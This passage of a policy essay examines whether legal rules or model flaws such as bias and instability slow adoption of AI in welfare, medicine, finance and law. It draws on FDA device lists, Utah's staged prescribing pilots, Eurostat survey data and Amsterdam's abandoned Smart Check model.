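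Legal exposure can deter an organisation only if it knows about the behaviour. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and it suspended the model only after journalists investigated it. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, which tested thoroughly, abandoned its model after a few months. An organisation that avoids testing may therefore keep a flawed model longer than one that tests.

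Companies rarely announce that they considered a model and rejected it, so the known cases are a poor sample. Rejections are probably more common than the public record suggests. Researchers could in principle detect them through surveys, or by checking whether adoption is slower in the fields where the law is strictest.

### Growth in medicine, finance and law

Medical devices show no such slowdown in the long run. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,247 devices that use AI in July 2025, including 253 authorised in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA had authorised only 10 in the first ten years after 1995. By September 2026 the total was 1,614, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

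About 96% of the devices on the 2025 list had come through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer does not have to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the output. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found the growth concentrated in specialties that rely on images. Researchers have also documented adversarial examples best in image models, so that weakness has not kept these models off the market, though authorisation does not show how many hospitals use a device.

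The list contained no device based on generative AI as of September 2026, although language models had been in wide public use for almost four years. Answers that vary from one run to the next are a plausible reason, since they make a product hard for its manufacturer to test. But the list omits rejected and abandoned applications, so it cannot show whether the FDA turned such devices down or companies never submitted them. In 2026 the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate these devices, so they are better described as delayed than refused. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the FDA's proposals include tests of competence, confirmation in clinical use and monitoring after release.

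Financial and law firms also use AI, but they often leave the decision to a person. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they already used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The American Bar Association found that 30% of lawyers reported AI use at their firms in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Both surveys may be out of date because the field is changing quickly.

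General figures on AI use in business can exaggerate how much businesses use it for decisions regulated by law. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) reports that 37% of German enterprises with at least ten staff used AI in 2026, including 73% of large ones. Of the enterprises using AI, 27% used it to automate workflows or decisions, which is about a tenth of all enterprises of this size. Far more used it to analyse text or create images, video or sound.

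### Prescribing in stages in Utah

A regulator can allow a model in a restricted field under close supervision, then relax that supervision as evidence accumulates. In January 2026 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, a physician reviews every renewal soon after the software issues it, and in the third, a physician reviews only a random sample. The software may not change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician.

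In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot that goes further, because its software can write new prescriptions. It treats mild to moderate acne in adults. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
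| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

Staging partly answers the objection that nobody can show compliance in advance, because the company collects the evidence while physicians can still prevent harm. But the number of patients limits the evidence. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. An average agreement rate can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and physicians reject the software's choice for four of them and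 for one of the other 90. Overall agreement would be 95%, enough to meet the target, while agreement for patients with dark skin would be 60%. None of the targets ABC News lists is for a specific group.

The main objections to the renewal pilot were about expertise and consultation. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions. It did not mention bias or inconsistent answers in its letter. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In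 Utah*, called the state's approach a flawed playbook for regulators.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the state did involve members of the board in the acne pilot. It also notes that practising medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a licence. That requirement would keep out even a perfectly fair and consistent model, so the state had to relax its rules before the model's behaviour could affect whether it was used.

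### Why businesses say they do not use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey in which businesses that do not use AI can give several reasons. Statistik Austria (2026) published the 2025 results as shares of all non-users with at least ten staff:

| Reason | EU | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Had never considered AI | 86% | 77% |
| Lack of expertise | 10% | 15% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 8% | 11% |
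| Concerns about data protection | 7% | 11% |
| Missing or poor data | 6% | 9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6% | 8% |
| Cost | 5% | 6% |
| Ethical concerns | 3% | 6% |
| AI not useful | 3% | 5% |

Legal uncertainty is the second most common reason EU businesses give for not using AI, behind skills and ahead of data and cost. It is cited much more often by businesses that considered AI and decided against it. Of these, 54% cited unclear legal consequences, 53% data protection and 70% expertise, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The 54% and the 8% come from the same answers, but differ because most non-users had never considered AI and so gave no reason for rejecting it.

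*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that companies with more than 250 employees most often cite a lack of expertise as their reason for not using AI (10.3%), followed by data protection (9.3%), legal uncertainty (8.1%) and cost (5.5%). Companies of this size are also by far the heaviest users of AI, so legal worries do not stop most of them.

A survey by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, found in 2025 that businesses struggled with a lack of time, a shortage of skilled staff and legal uncertainty, while employees' acceptance was a minor problem. In Baden-Württemberg, a survey by IAW (2026) found that businesses with no AI and no plans for it mainly saw no application for it, and mentioned legal uncertainty less prominently.

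The Eurostat survey has no answer option for bias, robustness or inconsistent results. A company that rejected a recruitment tool because it disadvantaged women could tick "unclear legal consequences", "ethical concerns" or neither. Another company might tick the legal answer because it worries about copyright. Even if every ethical concern were about bias, bias would be a reason for only 3% of non-users, or roughly a fifth of those that had considered AI. Spain's national statistics office, INE, reports 27% for ethical considerations and 61% for legal uncertainty, presumably also among businesses that had considered AI.

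The survey also leaves out the organisations the claim most applies to. Its industry codes exclude finance, health care and public administration, which include most lenders, hospitals and welfare offices. The British survey of financial firms is a useful exception because it offered model quality as a separate answer. The firms ranked the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest constraint outside regulation, ahead of a shortage of skills. Three quarters of them were already using AI, so the constraint probably affected how they used it more than whether they did.

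Comparing countries is another way to test how much legal uncertainty matters. The AI Act applies throughout the EU, but in 2025 the share of businesses using AI ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. A common rule cannot explain most of that range, although it could still reduce adoption everywhere. The EU average rose from 13% to 20% in a year, partly because the 2025 survey used a wider definition of AI. Among businesses that had considered AI, the share citing legal uncertainty also rose slightly, from 52.5% to 53.6%.

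### Rules or flaws as the obstacle

The legal changes of 2026 have prompted two opposing accounts of what keeps organisations from using models in regulated areas. One is that the rules were the obstacle. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU's postponement only provided more time. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were relieved by the delay. Their relief does not show that they had been refusing to use models, because a bank that already scores applicants with a classifier would also welcome 16 more months to prepare its documents.

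The other account is that weaker rules leave organisations exposed. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker, combines parts of both accounts. It accepts that the old American guidance for banks, written for conventional statistical models, created uncertainty that slowed the use of language models. It argues that regulators were right to stop applying the guidance to these models but should have replaced it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests a language model. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and contracts with suppliers often cap compensation at a year's fees.

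The piece also cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That is a weak measure of the danger from biased or unstable decisions, because very few such suits were filed in 2021 and many later ones concern other matters, such as copyright. Workday's long court case is better evidence that an organisation can face a costly lawsuit over alleged bias even when no AI-specific statute applies, but thousands of organisations still use Workday's software.

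If rules were the main obstacle, lenders and employers should adopt models faster where legislators have loosened or postponed them, even if the models do not improve. If fear of lawsuits or lost trust were the main obstacle, looser rules should make little difference, and better models or insurance should matter more. Nobody has yet published adoption figures that could separate these effects, and the models are improving while the rules change. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* gives a third explanation, that Europe lags mainly because capital and skills are scarce. The official surveys support the part about skills, but cost ranks below legal uncertainty in them.

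Some of the disagreement comes from treating regulation and model flaws as separate explanations. A requirement to test for bias is a burden only because models can be biased, and the burden grows if the organisation finds bias. Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and still could not show that the model was fair. A smaller city might decide not to try. In a survey, it could truthfully cite cost, lack of skills or legal uncertainty, although the underlying difficulty would be the model's behaviour.

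### The process that replaces the model

When an organisation blocks a flawed model, people still have to make the decisions. Amsterdam's caseworkers had also been biased, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described ending the pilot as "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked Pulitzer Center's reporters why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

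Their objection is fair in general but weaker for the model the city stopped. In the pilot, Smart Check was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers and sent more people to investigators, without finding errors much more reliably, so applicants probably lost nothing when the city went back to its old process. The objection would have been much stronger a few months earlier, when the reweighted model looked fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers. If the city had refused on principle to run a pilot, it would have rejected what then seemed the better option and would not have discovered that the improvement disappeared in live use.

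When an organisation abandons a model, it can also stop scrutinising the people the model was meant to assist. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias while developing Smart Check, a comparison organisations rarely make before introducing a model. The city has since promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but has postponed it several times.
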